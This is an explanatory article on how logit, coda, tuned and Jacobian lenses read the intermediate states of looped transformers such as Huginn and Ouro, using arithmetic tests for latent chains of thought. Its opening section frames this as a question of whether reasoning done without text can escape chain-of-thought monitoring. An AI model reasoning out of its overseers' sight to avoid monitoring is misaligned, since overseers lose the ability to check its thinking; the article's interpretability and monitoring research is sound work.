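# Reading the intermediate iterations of depth-recurrent transformers with the logit lens and the tuned lens

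## What is a depth-recurrent transformer, and what would hidden reasoning in it look like?

A depth-recurrent transformer, or looped transformer, is a language model that runs the same stack of layers several times, with the same weights, before it predicts each piece of text. An ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, runs each of its layers once. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) traces the idea back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Several groups have since released looped models with one to 3.5 billion parameters, and most of the work on their inner states concerns two of them, Huginn and Ouro. The repeated passes add computation for each word without producing any text, and this computation could amount to reasoning in steps. To find out, researchers convert the model's internal state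 after each pass into words, with tools called lenses.

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (65,536 tokens in Huginn). The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, 5,280 in Huginn and 2,048 in Ouro. This list is the hidden state at that position, and each layer updates it in two steps. Attention first brings in information from earlier positions, then a small feed-forward network transforms each position on its own. Each step adds its result to the list it received, and the running total across layers is called the residual stream.

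After the last layer, the output head rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix, called the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Sorting the tokens by score gives each one a rank, with rank 1 for the most likely. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

A model asked for (2 * 3) + 1 can answer "7" straight away, or it can first write "2 * 3 = 6" and continue from there, which is a written chain of thought. Once the "6" is in the text, every layer can use it while the model predicts later tokens. This matters because information only moves upward through the layers within a single pass of an ordinary transformer, so a result that first appears in layer 30 can reach layer 5 only as an emitted token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any long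 enough series of dependent steps in such a model has to pass through the written text, which serves as its working memory.

A loop provides another route by feeding the output of the last layer back into the first layer of the same stack, without producing a token in between.

Safety researchers read models' written reasoning to catch signs of misbehaviour, but this cannot reveal all of the reasoning if some of it can happen without text. Korbak and colleagues cite Huginn as an example of an architecture that "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares written reasoning with reasoning in hidden states, on mathematics and question answering, and reports that whether the hidden kind is harder to monitor depends on the task and the monitor. However, the hidden-state models it compared had weak or strong supervision,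 whereas Huginn learned from next-token prediction alone.

### Huginn and Ouro

Huginn-3.5B, which some papers list as Huginn-0125, comes from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, who trained it on 800 billion tokens. It stores only eight layers. Two prelude layers run once and encode the prompt. Four layers form the stack that repeats; Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, label them R1 to R4 and call each one a recurrent block. Two coda layers then run once on the result and lead into the output head. For a sequence of tokens x and r iterations, the whole computation is:

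```
e   = P(x)
s_0 ~ N(0, σ²I)
s_i = R(e, s_(i-1))    for i = 1, ..., r
p   = C(s_r)
```

P is the prelude, R is the repeated stack, C is the coda with the output head, and p holds the probabilities for the next token. The second line sets the starting state s_0 to random noise, which contains no information about the prompt. The prompt enters through e at every iteration, which is called input injection. The model concatenates e and the current state into 10,560 numbers, and a learned matrix reduces them to 5,280 before R1 runs.

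Geiping and colleagues motivate input injection by analogy with gradient descent, which takes repeated downhill steps from an arbitrary start towards the lowest point of a function. Every step needs the data that define the function. If the data entered only as the starting point, the outcome would depend on that starting point alone. Together, input injection and random starts push the model towards a state that is the same wherever the run began.

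During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of iterations, r, at random from a distribution with a mean of 32, in which most draws fall below the mean and a few lie far above it. To save memory, they traced each prediction error back through only the last eight iterations. After training, whoever runs the model chooses r.

If each execution of a layer counts as one virtual layer, a run with r iterations has a depth of 2 + 4r + 2, which is 132 at r = 32 and 68 at r = 16. Lu and colleagues use r = 16, as does *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026). Stopping at 16 iterations, half the training mean, lowers scores only slightly on many tests. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Huginn scores 69.5 per cent at 16 iterations and 69.9 per cent at 32.

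Huginn's depth of 68 at r = 16 is similar to that of a large ordinary transformer. Qwen3.6-27B, which Wang and Reid use for comparison, has 64 layers that each run once, so it has about as much room for hidden steps. Looping lets a model go deeper without storing more weights, but it does not save computation. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra loop is another full pass through the shared layers, with a matching delay.

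Ouro-2.6B, from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), runs all 48 of its layers four times, which gives 192 virtual layers. It has no prelude or coda. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also has no input injection. The embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the raw tokens, enter at the first loop, and each later loop receives only the previous loop's output. The model's design is partly a response to unstable training. Zhu and colleagues began with 24 layers and eight loops, but cut the loops to four after sudden spikes in the training loss. They then made the 2.6B version by duplicating the 24 layers.

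For anyone who wants to read the intermediate states, the training target matters more than the layer count. Huginn learned from one prediction per position, the one that comes out after the coda. Ouro makes a prediction at the end of every loop, and all four count towards the loss, an arrangement known as per-loop supervision. If ℓ(t) is the error of the prediction after loop t, Zhu and colleagues minimised, for each token,

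```
Σ_t p(t) · ℓ(t)  −  β · H(p)
```

Here p(t) is the probability of stopping after loop t. It comes from a small extra component, the exit gate, which also lets the model stop early when it is in use. H(p) is the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how evenly the gate spreads them over the four loops, and β sets the weight of this entropy term. Later loops tend to have lower error, so without the entropy term the gate would give them more probability. They would then get more training, which would lower their error further, until nearly all the probability was on the last loop.

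Ouro's output head has therefore been trained directly on the state at the end of each loop. Huginn's training applied a loss only at the end of each run, but the number of iterations varied. The state after ten iterations was the final state in some training steps and an intermediate one in others, so the coda has had some training on it too. The coda has had no such training on the outputs of R1, R2 and R3, because they never feed into it directly.

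The two models also differ in where they keep the prompt. Olszowiec and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to the loop's starting state at the last position of the prompt. With noise four times the size of the state, Ouro produced broken text or fluent text about something else. Huginn gave broken answers and refusals at its usual rates even with noise fifty times the size of the state. This is expected from its training, since its starting state is noise anyway and it receives the prompt again at each iteration. Ouro, by contrast, keeps the prompt only in the looped state after the first step.

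### What the extra iterations could be doing

Huginn performs better with more iterations. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it got nothing right with one iteration and 35 or 42 per cent right with 32, depending on how strictly answers were matched. Huginn wrote out its working in that test, so the score reflects both visible and hidden steps. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, its accuracy without worked examples rose from 35 per cent with one iteration to 70 per cent with 32. The benefit levels off sooner for simple recall. On SciQ, another set of science questions, Huginn reached 92.1 per cent with eight iterations and 93.5 per cent with 32.

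Two quite different explanations fit figures like these.

The more ambitious account is a latent chain of thought, in which the hidden states pass through a sequence of intermediate results and the model uses each result to compute the next without writing any of them out. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that looped models can simulate chain-of-thought reasoning, but training on ordinary text may not produce a model that does.

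The alternative is iterative refinement. The first iterations produce a rough guess at the answer, and the later ones improve it. The model never holds the solution to a sub-problem that it needs for the next stage.

The literature does not always distinguish hidden reasoning from gradual refinement. Zhu and colleagues describe Ouro's hidden states as a latent chain of thought and, in the same sentence, as progressively refining a representation. *Solve the Loop* (2026) goes further and treats even written chain of thought as a form of refinement. The distinction is testable only if it rests on whether intermediate results occur and the answer depends on them.

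The sum (2 * 3) + 1 shows what to look for, and Lu and colleagues use it for that purpose. The intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. Each is a single token, so once a lens has turned the states into scores, one can follow both ranks from iteration to iteration. (A falling rank number means a token is moving towards the top. In a vocabulary of 65,536, a token placed at random would sit around rank 33,000 on average.)

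If the model uses a latent chain of thought, multiplying first and adding afterwards, Lu and colleagues expect the rank of "6" to drop first. The rank of "7" should stay high until the rank of "6" has dropped, then fall below it by the end.

Under refinement, the rank of "7" should fall toward 1 from the start, perhaps quickly at first and then more slowly, and "6" need not lead at any point. The rank of "6" may well fall too, because the question calls for a number and most digits should become likelier than most words. But "6" should rank about as high as digits that play no part in the calculation, such as "4" or "9".

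Refinement and a real chain of steps can be hard to tell apart when the intermediate result is close to the answer. Since 6 is a plausible wrong first guess at 7, refining "6" into "7" would give the same order of ranks as a real chain. A single sum can't show which happened. Sums whose intermediate result is far from the answer give better evidence. In (2 * 4) - 7, an early "8" before the final "1" would be hard to explain as a near miss.

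Both accounts so far also assume that the model takes about one step per iteration. The architecture doesn't require this, and the model could work on several things in parallel. When they designed Huginn, Geiping and colleagues hoped it would explore multiple directions at once instead of thinking in a line. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* likewise allows for several latent thoughts in each iteration. In that case the ranks of "6" and "7" would improve together, and the absence of a delay between them would be little evidence about whether the model had computed 6.

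The whole calculation could also fit inside one iteration. In Huginn, that would mean getting from 6 to 7 within the four layers R1 to R4. Ouro has far more room, because each loop is a complete 48-layer transformer. Blayney and colleagues found that each loop of a looped model often goes through the same sequence of stages that an ordinary model spreads over its full depth. Ouro's attention pattern within a loop closely resembles that of the Llama family of ordinary models, while Huginn's resembled no ordinary model they knew of. The timing of Ouro's predictions also suggests that a calculation could fit inside one loop. Olszowiec and colleagues found that the top-ranked prediction after the first iteration was already the final one for 76 to 89 per cent of answer tokens in Ouro and two other looped models, against 33 per cent in Huginn. Much of any answer is easy filler, so this does not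 show that hard steps finish that early. But if the answer to a sum is in place after the first loop, any chain of steps that led to it must have run inside that loop. A reading taken once per loop would miss that chain, and only readings after individual layers could show the order of its steps.

Some of the model's computation may also not correspond to any tokens. On one GSM8K question, Geiping and colleagues tracked Huginn's hidden state at the token "3" and found that it followed a repeating orbit instead of settling on a point. They suggest that such orbits could help with arithmetic, as periodic patterns do in some ordinary transformers. If so, part of the computation lies in how the state changes from one iteration to the next. A lens only ranks tokens for one state at a time, so it could miss this computation even if the model were reasoning in steps.

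## How does a lens turn an intermediate state into words?

A lens applies a language model's output head, normally the last step, to a state from somewhere in the middle. The four lenses that researchers use on looped models differ in what they do to the state first. The logit lens leaves it unchanged, while the coda lens runs it through the model's own closing layers. The tuned lens applies a trained correction, and the Jacobian lens applies a correction calculated from the model's derivatives.

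The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token, of the same length as the hidden state. To score a token, the model multiplies the state by that token's vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The score is high when the two vectors point in the same direction. A lens can therefore find "6" in an intermediate state only if the state, after any correction, points in the direction of the vector for "6".

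### The logit lens

The logit lens is the oldest and simplest of the four. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to the writer nostalgebraist in 2020. For Huginn, Lu and colleagues write it as

```
z = RMSNorm(s) W_U
```

Here s is the hidden state after some layer, W_U is the unembedding matrix and z holds the scores. RMSNorm, the rescaling step of the output head, divides the state by its root mean square, so its overall size has no effect, and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Lu and colleagues take the scores at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. Some versions of the formula, including the one in Barez and colleagues' survey, leave out the normalisation. Omitting it can change the tokens' ranks, because the learned weights alter the direction of the state.

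The logit lens has no parameters of its own and needs no training data, so nobody can tune it, even by accident, to give the result they want. But it assumes that middle layers encode information in the same form as the last layer. The residual stream makes this plausible, since whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer changes it. However, training a model only on its final output doesn't directly encourage it to keep its middle states readable.

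In some models the assumption fails outright. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reported that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT Neo, two families of ordinary transformers. The paper also describes a subtler problem, representational drift, in which different layers represent the same feature in different ways. If "6" ranks 20,000th, therefore, the state may not contain a 6, or it may contain one in a direction that the output head does not use.

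### The coda lens

In Huginn, the logit lens skips the two coda layers, which normally prepare the state for the output head. Lu and colleagues put them back:

```
z = RMSNorm(C(RMSNorm(s))) W_U
```

In this formula C stands for the two coda layers alone, without the output head.

When applied after R4, the coda lens performs the same calculation that the model does when it stops. At the end of iteration 5, for example, it gives exactly the prediction that Huginn would have made with r set to 5 and the same starting noise. In Ouro, the plain logit lens at the end of each loop likewise gives exactly the prediction that the model would have made if it had stopped there.

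The coda lens may fail after R1, R2 or R3, whose outputs the coda never received in training.

The coda layers are also full transformer layers with attention, so they need the states at every position. They can move information from earlier positions to the last one and do further computation. If the coda lens ranks "7" first after R4, the state may already have held a 7, or the two coda layers may have worked it out from something else in the state. The difference doesn't matter for finding out what the model would output at that point, but it limits what we can learn from the lens about the calculation inside the loop.

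### The tuned lens

A toy model shows how the logit lens can go wrong and what a correction would have to do. Let each hidden state have two numbers and the vocabulary three tokens, and leave out the normalisation. The unembedding lists are

```
"6"   = ( 1,  0)
"7"   = ( 0,  1)
"the" = (-1, -1)
```

Suppose an early layer stores a 6 as (0, 2), and later layers turn this into (2, 0) before the output head. Applying the logit lens to the early state gives the scores below. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

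```
state (0, 2)    score    probability
"6"               0         0.117
"7"               2         0.867
"the"            -2         0.016
```

The state holds a 6, but the lens gives "7" with a probability of 0.87. A researcher studying (2 * 3) + 1 would wrongly conclude that the model had already computed the final answer, so this "7" is more harmful than an obviously meaningless token.

A quarter turn, which maps any state (x, y) to (y, -x), corrects the reading. It moves (0, 2) to (2, 0), which swaps the scores of "6" and "7", so "6" now has the 0.87 that "7" had before.

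The tuned lens finds such maps by training. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues fit a translator, which consists of a square matrix A and a list of offsets b:

```
z = RMSNorm(s A + b) W_U
```

A map of this form is called affine. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only A and b, so as to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities:

```
KL(p || q) = Σ p(token) · log( p(token) / q(token) )
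```

Here p is the model's final prediction, q is the prediction read through the lens, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. The method needs only ordinary unlabeled text, because the target is the model's own output.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, fitted translators of this kind to looped models with up to 2.45 billion parameters. They wrote A as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, plus a learned matrix that starts at zero, so training begins from the logit lens and moves away from it only where this reduces the divergence. They trained each model's translators for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens in total. They also confirmed that the lens reproduced the logit lens when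 the correction was held at zero, and that the reading at full depth reproduced the model's own output.

The method's weakness is that it trains the translator to match the model's final prediction, which can depend on work that later layers do. Suppose the toy model is given the prompt (2 * 3) + 1. The early layer multiplies and stores the 6 as (0, 2), as before. This time the later layers fetch the "+ 1" from an earlier position, do the addition and finish at (0, 2), which the output head correctly turns into "7". If a translator is fitted on sums like this one, the quarter turn, which reads the stored 6 correctly, has a divergence of 1.5 from the final prediction, while leaving the state as it is has a divergence of zero. Training will therefore settle on the map that turns the stored 6 into "7", at a layer where the model has not yet added anything.

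Real training text is more varied than this, so a shortcut helps only if it holds across many passages. But a real hidden state has thousands of entries, some of which carry traces of the prompt, and any entry that correlates with the answer can help a translator predict it. Barez and colleagues raise the same objection to probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states. A successful probe may show only that a property can be computed from the state, not that the state encodes it. They add that the risk grows with the complexity of the map. The risk is fairly low for an affine translator. The coda lens, with two complete layers, is the most complex of the four, although nobody trained it to read intermediate states.

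This bias complicates the study of latent chains of thought, because training penalises the tuned lens for ranking "6" first whenever the model is about to output "7". Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. A missing "6" in a tuned-lens reading is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't compute it. If "6" does rank first before "7" does, that is stronger evidence that the model computed it, since training discourages that ranking.

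A closer match to the final prediction does not always bring more information. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on features of lens readings, such as the rank of the output token at each layer, to predict whether ordinary language models had answered trivia questions correctly. Across three Llama models, the classifiers were right 77.6 to 78.2 per cent of the time with the logit lens and 77.5 to 77.9 per cent with the tuned lens. Detecting a wrong answer is a different task from spotting an intermediate result, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer the tuned lens by default.

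### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues took another approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their Jacobian lens is based on measuring what the later layers do with a state, and it uses no prediction as a training target.

If one entry of an intermediate state changes slightly, every entry of a later state shifts a little in response. The Jacobian is the table of all these responses, with one row for each entry of the later state and one column for each entry of the earlier one. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the method takes an average over many passages of text:

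```
J_v = E[ ∂s_t / ∂s_v ]
z   = RMSNorm(s_v J_vᵀ) W_U
```

The index v marks the layer to read, t marks the later layer that serves as the target, and E stands for the average. Wang and Reid computed this average from 1,000 128-token Wikipedia passages, skipping the first 16 positions of each. In the original definition, the target is the final layer, and the average covers a state's effect on later positions in the text as well as its own. As a result, the lens can pick up a word that the model is disposed to use several tokens later.

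In the toy model, the later layers only perform the quarter turn, so the Jacobian is that quarter turn. Multiplying (0, 2) by it gives (2, 0), and the lens returns "6" without any fitting to outputs.

The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens differ in how they treat features that merely correlate with the answer. If the later layers don't use such a feature, changing it has no effect on the target, so its derivative is zero and the Jacobian lens gives it no weight. The tuned lens's trained translator would use it. The Jacobian lens can still show a result before the model has computed it. When later layers turn a stored 6 into a 7, the stored 6 influences the 7, and that influence enters the average. The method relies on varied text, in which a stored 6 should promote "6" itself across many passages but affect any particular later result in only some of them.

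The lens relies on two approximations. First, it treats the later layers as linear, multiplying the whole state by a derivative that describes only the effect of a small change. Second, it uses the same matrix, an average of Jacobians across prompts, for every prompt. Wang and Reid point out that this average is informative only where the Jacobians of individual prompts agree. They agree close to the target, but across tens of layers they come to depend on the prompt, and much of the average cancels out.

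This cancellation makes the lens hard to validate by the usual standard, which is agreement with the model's final output. In the ordinary transformer Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and Reid read states 39 layers before the target, and the top-ranked token matched the final output only 2 per cent of the time. Yet the same lens recovered a specific concept that the prompt never named. They therefore test whether the lens ranks the relevant token well above its chance position, which is halfway down the vocabulary, and whether changing the state along the token's direction changes the model's behaviour.

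Barez and colleagues list two further limits. The lens works best at middle depths, roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier readings are noisy, and later ones increasingly resemble the output. The lens also returns single tokens, so a word that the vocabulary splits into pieces may appear only as a fragment. If "photo" ranks first, it could stand for "photoperiodism" or something else. The logit, tuned and coda lenses share this problem, which is one reason single-digit sums are convenient tests.

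### What changes when the layers repeat

In an ordinary transformer, "the state after layer 3" identifies one list of numbers per position, but Huginn at r = 16 runs layer R3 sixteen times, so "the state after R3" could be any of sixteen lists.

Standard recording software attaches a small function, called a hook, to each layer and stores the layer's output under the layer's name. In a looped model, the hook runs at every iteration and overwrites the output it stored before. Wang and Reid warn that such a recorder keeps only the last iteration's state, without raising an error. A researcher could therefore fit a lens to states from the final iteration alone while believing that they covered the whole loop.

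The remedy is virtual unrolling, which gives each virtual layer its own index and its own record. Wang and Reid number them from zero:

```
Huginn:  v = 2 + 4k + i     k = iteration, i = 0 to 3 for R1 to R4
Ouro:    v = 48k + i        k = loop,      i = 0 to 47 for the layers
```

Both k and i start at zero, so R3 in Huginn's eighth iteration is virtual layer 2 + 28 + 2 = 32. Lu and colleagues use the same unrolled view but count from one, so this is their state 33. Wang and Reid's software puts a stand-in at each virtual layer that responds only when that layer runs. The lens formulas then apply unchanged. The Jacobians are exact for the unrolled model because the chain of derivatives passes through every execution separately, even though the weights are reused.

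Wang and Reid document three more traps, and none of them triggers an error message either:

- Huginn's code can run some iterations without tracking derivatives, to save memory. If the user passes a single number of steps, all of the iterations run that way, and every Jacobian through the loop comes out as exactly zero.
- Huginn starts from random noise, so unless the researcher fixes the random seed, a lens averages over computations that do not match.
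- Gradient checkpointing, a common way to save memory, repeats part of the forward pass while computing derivatives. The hooks fire again, and the count of virtual layers goes wrong.

Their tests for these faults are easy to copy. They check that each execution of a layer gives different states, that the last virtual layer reproduces the model's own scores, that two runs with the same seed match bit for bit, and that the Jacobian is nonzero at every iteration.

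### One translator for each layer, or one for each execution?

The logit lens and the coda lens use the same map at every iteration, so if "6" ranks higher after iteration 4 than after iteration 3, the state must have changed. With a fitted lens, a researcher can fit either a separate map for each execution of R3 or a single map for all of them, a choice that does not arise in ordinary transformers.

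Separate translators fit each state best, but they make iterations harder to compare. Two independently trained translators may predict the answer in different ways, so a jump in the rank of "7" between iterations could come from the translators rather than the states. A shared translator avoids this problem, but it has to fit both early iterations, which may be far from the final prediction, and late ones, which may have nearly settled. If settled states dominate its training, early iterations could appear to contain less information than they do.

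Wang and Reid's Jacobian maps give some evidence on whether sharing can work. They compared maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern of entries and 0 for unrelated ones. For Huginn, they fitted two sets of maps, one targeting the end of iteration 8 and the other the end of iteration 12. Maps at the same distance from their targets had a similarity of 0.9991, so either set could replace the other. Misaligning the two sets by one iteration lowered the similarity to 0.43. In Ouro, maps at matching distances had an average similarity of 0.885.

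The pattern disappeared when the model's final state was the common target. In Ouro, maps for the same layer in different loops had a similarity of 0.676, below the 0.711 for all pairs of virtual layers. Sharing a translator across iterations is therefore well supported when the target moves with the state, for instance from R2 in each iteration to the end of the next one. The standard tuned lens instead trains every translator to match the final prediction. The Jacobian results suggest using separate translators in that case, although similarity between derivative maps is only indirect evidence about trained translators. Kapl and colleagues index their translators by depth in the unrolled model, so a layer that runs twice has two translators.

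Using a separate translator for each block application takes many parameters in a model as wide as Huginn. Its hidden state has 5,280 entries, so A has 5,280 × 5,280 = 27,878,400 entries and b has 5,280, for a total of about 27.9 million parameters per translator. At r = 16, the four recurrent blocks run 16 times each, and translators for all 64 block applications have 1.78 billion parameters, about half as many as Huginn itself. At r = 32, the average in training, the total is 3.57 billion, slightly more than the model's 3.5 billion. Four shared translators, one for each recurrent block, would need only 112 million. Ouro's states have 2,048 entries, so each translator needs only 4.2 million parameters, but covering the 191 virtual layers before the last would still take about 800 million. A Jacobian lens has matrices of the same size but no offsets, so it needs almost as much storage.

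| Lens | Step before the output head | What the lens is fitted to | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Nothing beyond the model's own training | Results in directions that the output head does not use; it can also show the wrong token with high probability |
| Coda lens | Huginn's two coda layers | Nothing beyond the model's own training, in which the coda received only outputs of R4 | Results in the states after R1 to R3; the difference between what the state held and what the coda worked out |
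| Tuned lens | A trained matrix and offsets | The model's final prediction | Intermediate results that differ from the final answer |
| Jacobian lens | An average matrix of derivatives | The average effect of a state on a chosen later state | Results whose effect varies between prompts or fades with distance from the target |

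## Why does readability change from one recurrent block to the next?

In Huginn, a lens that works after one recurrent block can fail after the next. Lu and colleagues found this by applying the logit lens and the coda lens to the same states. After R1 and R2, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". The results reversed after R4, where the coda lens gave digits and the logit lens gave words such as "friendships".

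Their test used 100 arithmetic problems from a set of 2,000 that OpenAI built for GPT-3. Each problem combines three one-digit numbers, as in (9 + 8) * 2. A system message told Huginn to return only the final answer, and four examples showed bare answers, so the model did not write out its working. Huginn ran once per question, for 16 iterations, and Lu and colleagues read the state at the last prompt position after every layer. They tracked the rank of the token that Huginn finally predicted, whether or not it was correct. This is the right target for testing a lens because Huginn gets only 19 per cent of these problems right, and a good lens should show its mistakes too.

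In ordinary transformers, the logit lens often shows a rough guess in early layers that improves smoothly with depth. Lu and colleagues reasoned that a smooth curve in Huginn would be strong evidence against a latent chain of thought, but they found that the rank rose and fell with the four-block cycle, by so much that they plotted it on a logarithmic scale. Under the logit lens, the rank became much worse after every R4, while under the coda lens it was good only after R4.

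The tokens they print for one question at iteration 16 show how far apart the two readings are:

| State after | Logit lens, top five | Coda lens, top five |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| R3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

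Both entries in the last row come from the same 5,280 numbers. The coda lens after the last R4 is the model's own calculation, so Huginn's answer here began with "6". The logit lens showed no sign of that answer.

The odd words are not entirely specific to R4. "Unity", for example, is fourth after R2, third after R3 and second after R4. In this example, at least, R4 seems to remove the digits from the directions that the output head uses, so the tokens ranked below them move up.

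### How the readings develop over the iterations

Lu and colleagues print the top five tokens for three questions at iterations 1, 8 and 16. The next table shows how many of those 15 tokens are a digit or a minus sign, and so could begin a whole number.

| State after | Logit lens, iterations 1 / 8 / 16 | Coda lens, iterations 1 / 8 / 16 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 / 8 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| R2 | 0 / 9 / 10 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
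| R3 | 0 / 12 / 13 | 3 / 6 / 13 |
| R4 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 15 / 15 |

At iteration 1, the readings hardly depend on the question. The coda lens after R4 gives the same five tokens for all three questions: "-", "Question", "Your", "Answer" and "The". The logit lens gives spaces and Markdown symbols after R1 to R3. Every 3 in the table counts the token "-" once per question. This token could be a minus sign, since three of the four worked examples have negative answers, or a bullet point.

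The difference between the lenses is clear by iteration 8 and changes little by iteration 16, except at R3. There the coda lens shows 6 number tokens at iteration 8 and 13 at iteration 16, as many as the logit lens, even though the coda never received R3's output in training. The counts over all 100 questions agree with the small sample at the extremes. After R4, nearly all of the top five tokens are numeric under the coda lens, and almost none are under the logit lens.

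However, with only ten digits and five places in each list, a given digit has a good chance of appearing whatever the model is computing. Under the logit lens, both "3" and "5" appear in 17 of the 18 lists from R1 to R3 at iterations 8 and 16, although the three questions have different predicted answers at iteration 8. The lens may partly be showing that a digit should come next, with little information about which one.

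The top tokens suggest the same thing, assuming Lu and colleagues printed them in order of score. At iteration 16, Huginn's answers to the three questions began with 1, 6 and 6. After R3, the logit lens ranked 2, 3 and 5 first, and the coda lens ranked 8, 3 and 5 first. So for two of the three questions, both lenses ranked the same digit first after R3, but the model output a different one after R4. R4 may therefore change the answer as well as the form in which the state stores it. Three questions are far too few to establish that, but they are a reason not to treat R4 as only a change of format.

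The end of the repeated stack is the clear place to read the model's current prediction. Olszowiec and colleagues read looped models only there, because every iteration ends at the same point in the network. In Huginn, this means reading the state after R4 through the coda. In a five-week student project of January 2026, von Busch also passed Huginn's states through the coda, and reported that answers shifted from incorrect to correct over the iterations. Reading only after R4 leaves three-quarters of the loop's states unexamined. As a compromise, when Lu and colleagues later looked for intermediate results, they used the logit lens after R3 and the coda lens after R4.

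### Does R4 differ because two parts of the model use its output?

Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 stands out because its output goes both to R1, for the next iteration, and to the coda, after the last one. The outputs of R1, R2 and R3 go only to the next block. Serving both R1 and the coda might force R4 to store information in an unusual form.

This explains why R4 could differ, but not why the logit lens fails there. The path from R4 to R1 starts with a learned matrix, and the coda has two full layers, so both can adapt to almost any format. R4's output therefore doesn't have to be directly readable by the output head. The outputs of R1 to R3 don't have to be either, yet the logit lens decodes them as digits, so their readability may need explaining more than R4's unreadability does.

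In Ouro, the state at the end of each loop feeds both the output head and the next loop, yet the logit lens reads it well. So having two uses doesn't by itself make a state unreadable. Whether the output head is one of those uses seems to matter more.

Blayney and colleagues counted neurons that raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. Ouro, which has no coda, has such neurons inside its repeated stack, whereas in the other looped models they examined, these neurons tend to be in the coda. If it is mostly the coda that turns a result into a token, R4 does not have to.

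Huginn's normalisation also weakens the usual argument for the logit lens, that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there. Huginn rescales the running total itself, after attention and again after the feed-forward network:

```
x̂  = n(x + Attention(n(x)))
x' = n(x̂ + FeedForward(n(x̂)))
```

Here n is a normalisation, so one pass through R1 to R4 rescales the running total eight times. If the learned weights in these normalisations differ between blocks, they could turn the state away from the output head's directions even if its content doesn't change. Nobody has measured how much of the jump at R4 comes from this.

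Another possible explanation, also untested, is that some of the readable digits at R1 to R3 are copied from the question. Huginn uses the same matrix to embed tokens at the input and score them at the output, as a compatibility note by Wang and Reid shows. If attention copies a digit's embedding to the last position with little change, the logit lens will rank that digit highly. Comparing the top tokens with the digits in each question would be a simple check.

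### How can the states settle and still keep changing?

Blayney and colleagues show that a looped model can reach a point where each iteration repeats the previous one exactly, while the state still changes from block to block within the iteration. The swings in Lu and colleagues' curves therefore don't necessarily mean that Huginn never settles.

Their argument starts from a fixed point, a state that a full pass through the loop returns unchanged. In Huginn's case, let s* be such a state after R4, with the encoded prompt e held constant. Let a* be the state that R1 produces from it:

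```
s* = R4(R3(R2(R1(e, s*))))
a* = R1(e, s*)
```

Applying R1 to both sides of the first line gives

```
R1(e, s*) = R1(e, R4(R3(R2(R1(e, s*)))))
       a* = R1(e, R4(R3(R2(a*))))
```

So a* is also a fixed point of the same cycle when it starts at R2. Repeating the step twice more gives fixed points after R2 and R3. The state then cycles through the same four points in every iteration, which Blayney and colleagues call a cyclic fixed point.

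In the toy model used earlier to explain the tuned lens, one block could turn (2, 0) into (0, 2) and the next could turn it back. The logit lens would then alternate between "6" and "7" forever, even though the model had settled completely.

The proposition allows the four points to coincide, but Lu and colleagues' readings rule that out for Huginn. The logit lens gives digits after R3 and odd words after R4, whereas it would give the same result for both if the states were identical.

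The proposition also doesn't guarantee that a model reaches a fixed point in the first place. To check, Blayney and colleagues ran looped models for 128 iterations on 256 random examples from GSM8K, each with a word problem and its written solution. They treated the last iteration as an approximate fixed point and measured

```
distance(l, r) = ‖ h(l, r) − h(l, 128) ‖
```

where h(l, r) is the state after layer l in iteration r. The measure compares each layer only with itself. In Huginn the distance fell rapidly for every layer. It also fell rapidly in a Llama model to which other researchers had added a loop, and in a small looped model called Parcae. Ouro-1.4B, the smaller version of Ouro, kept drifting.

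Input injection seems to be part of the reason. Blayney and colleagues built untrained 12-layer looped models with different normalisation schemes and ran each with and without injection, using five random seeds. None was stable without injection. Adding it stabilised all the schemes except Ouro's.

The repeating orbit that Geiping and colleagues found at the token "3" is a different kind of cycle because it takes several iterations to complete. Blayney and colleagues searched the GSM8K test set for such cases and found that about 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues used, the rate rose to 0.14 per cent. The exact rates depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but orbits were rare under every setting they tried.

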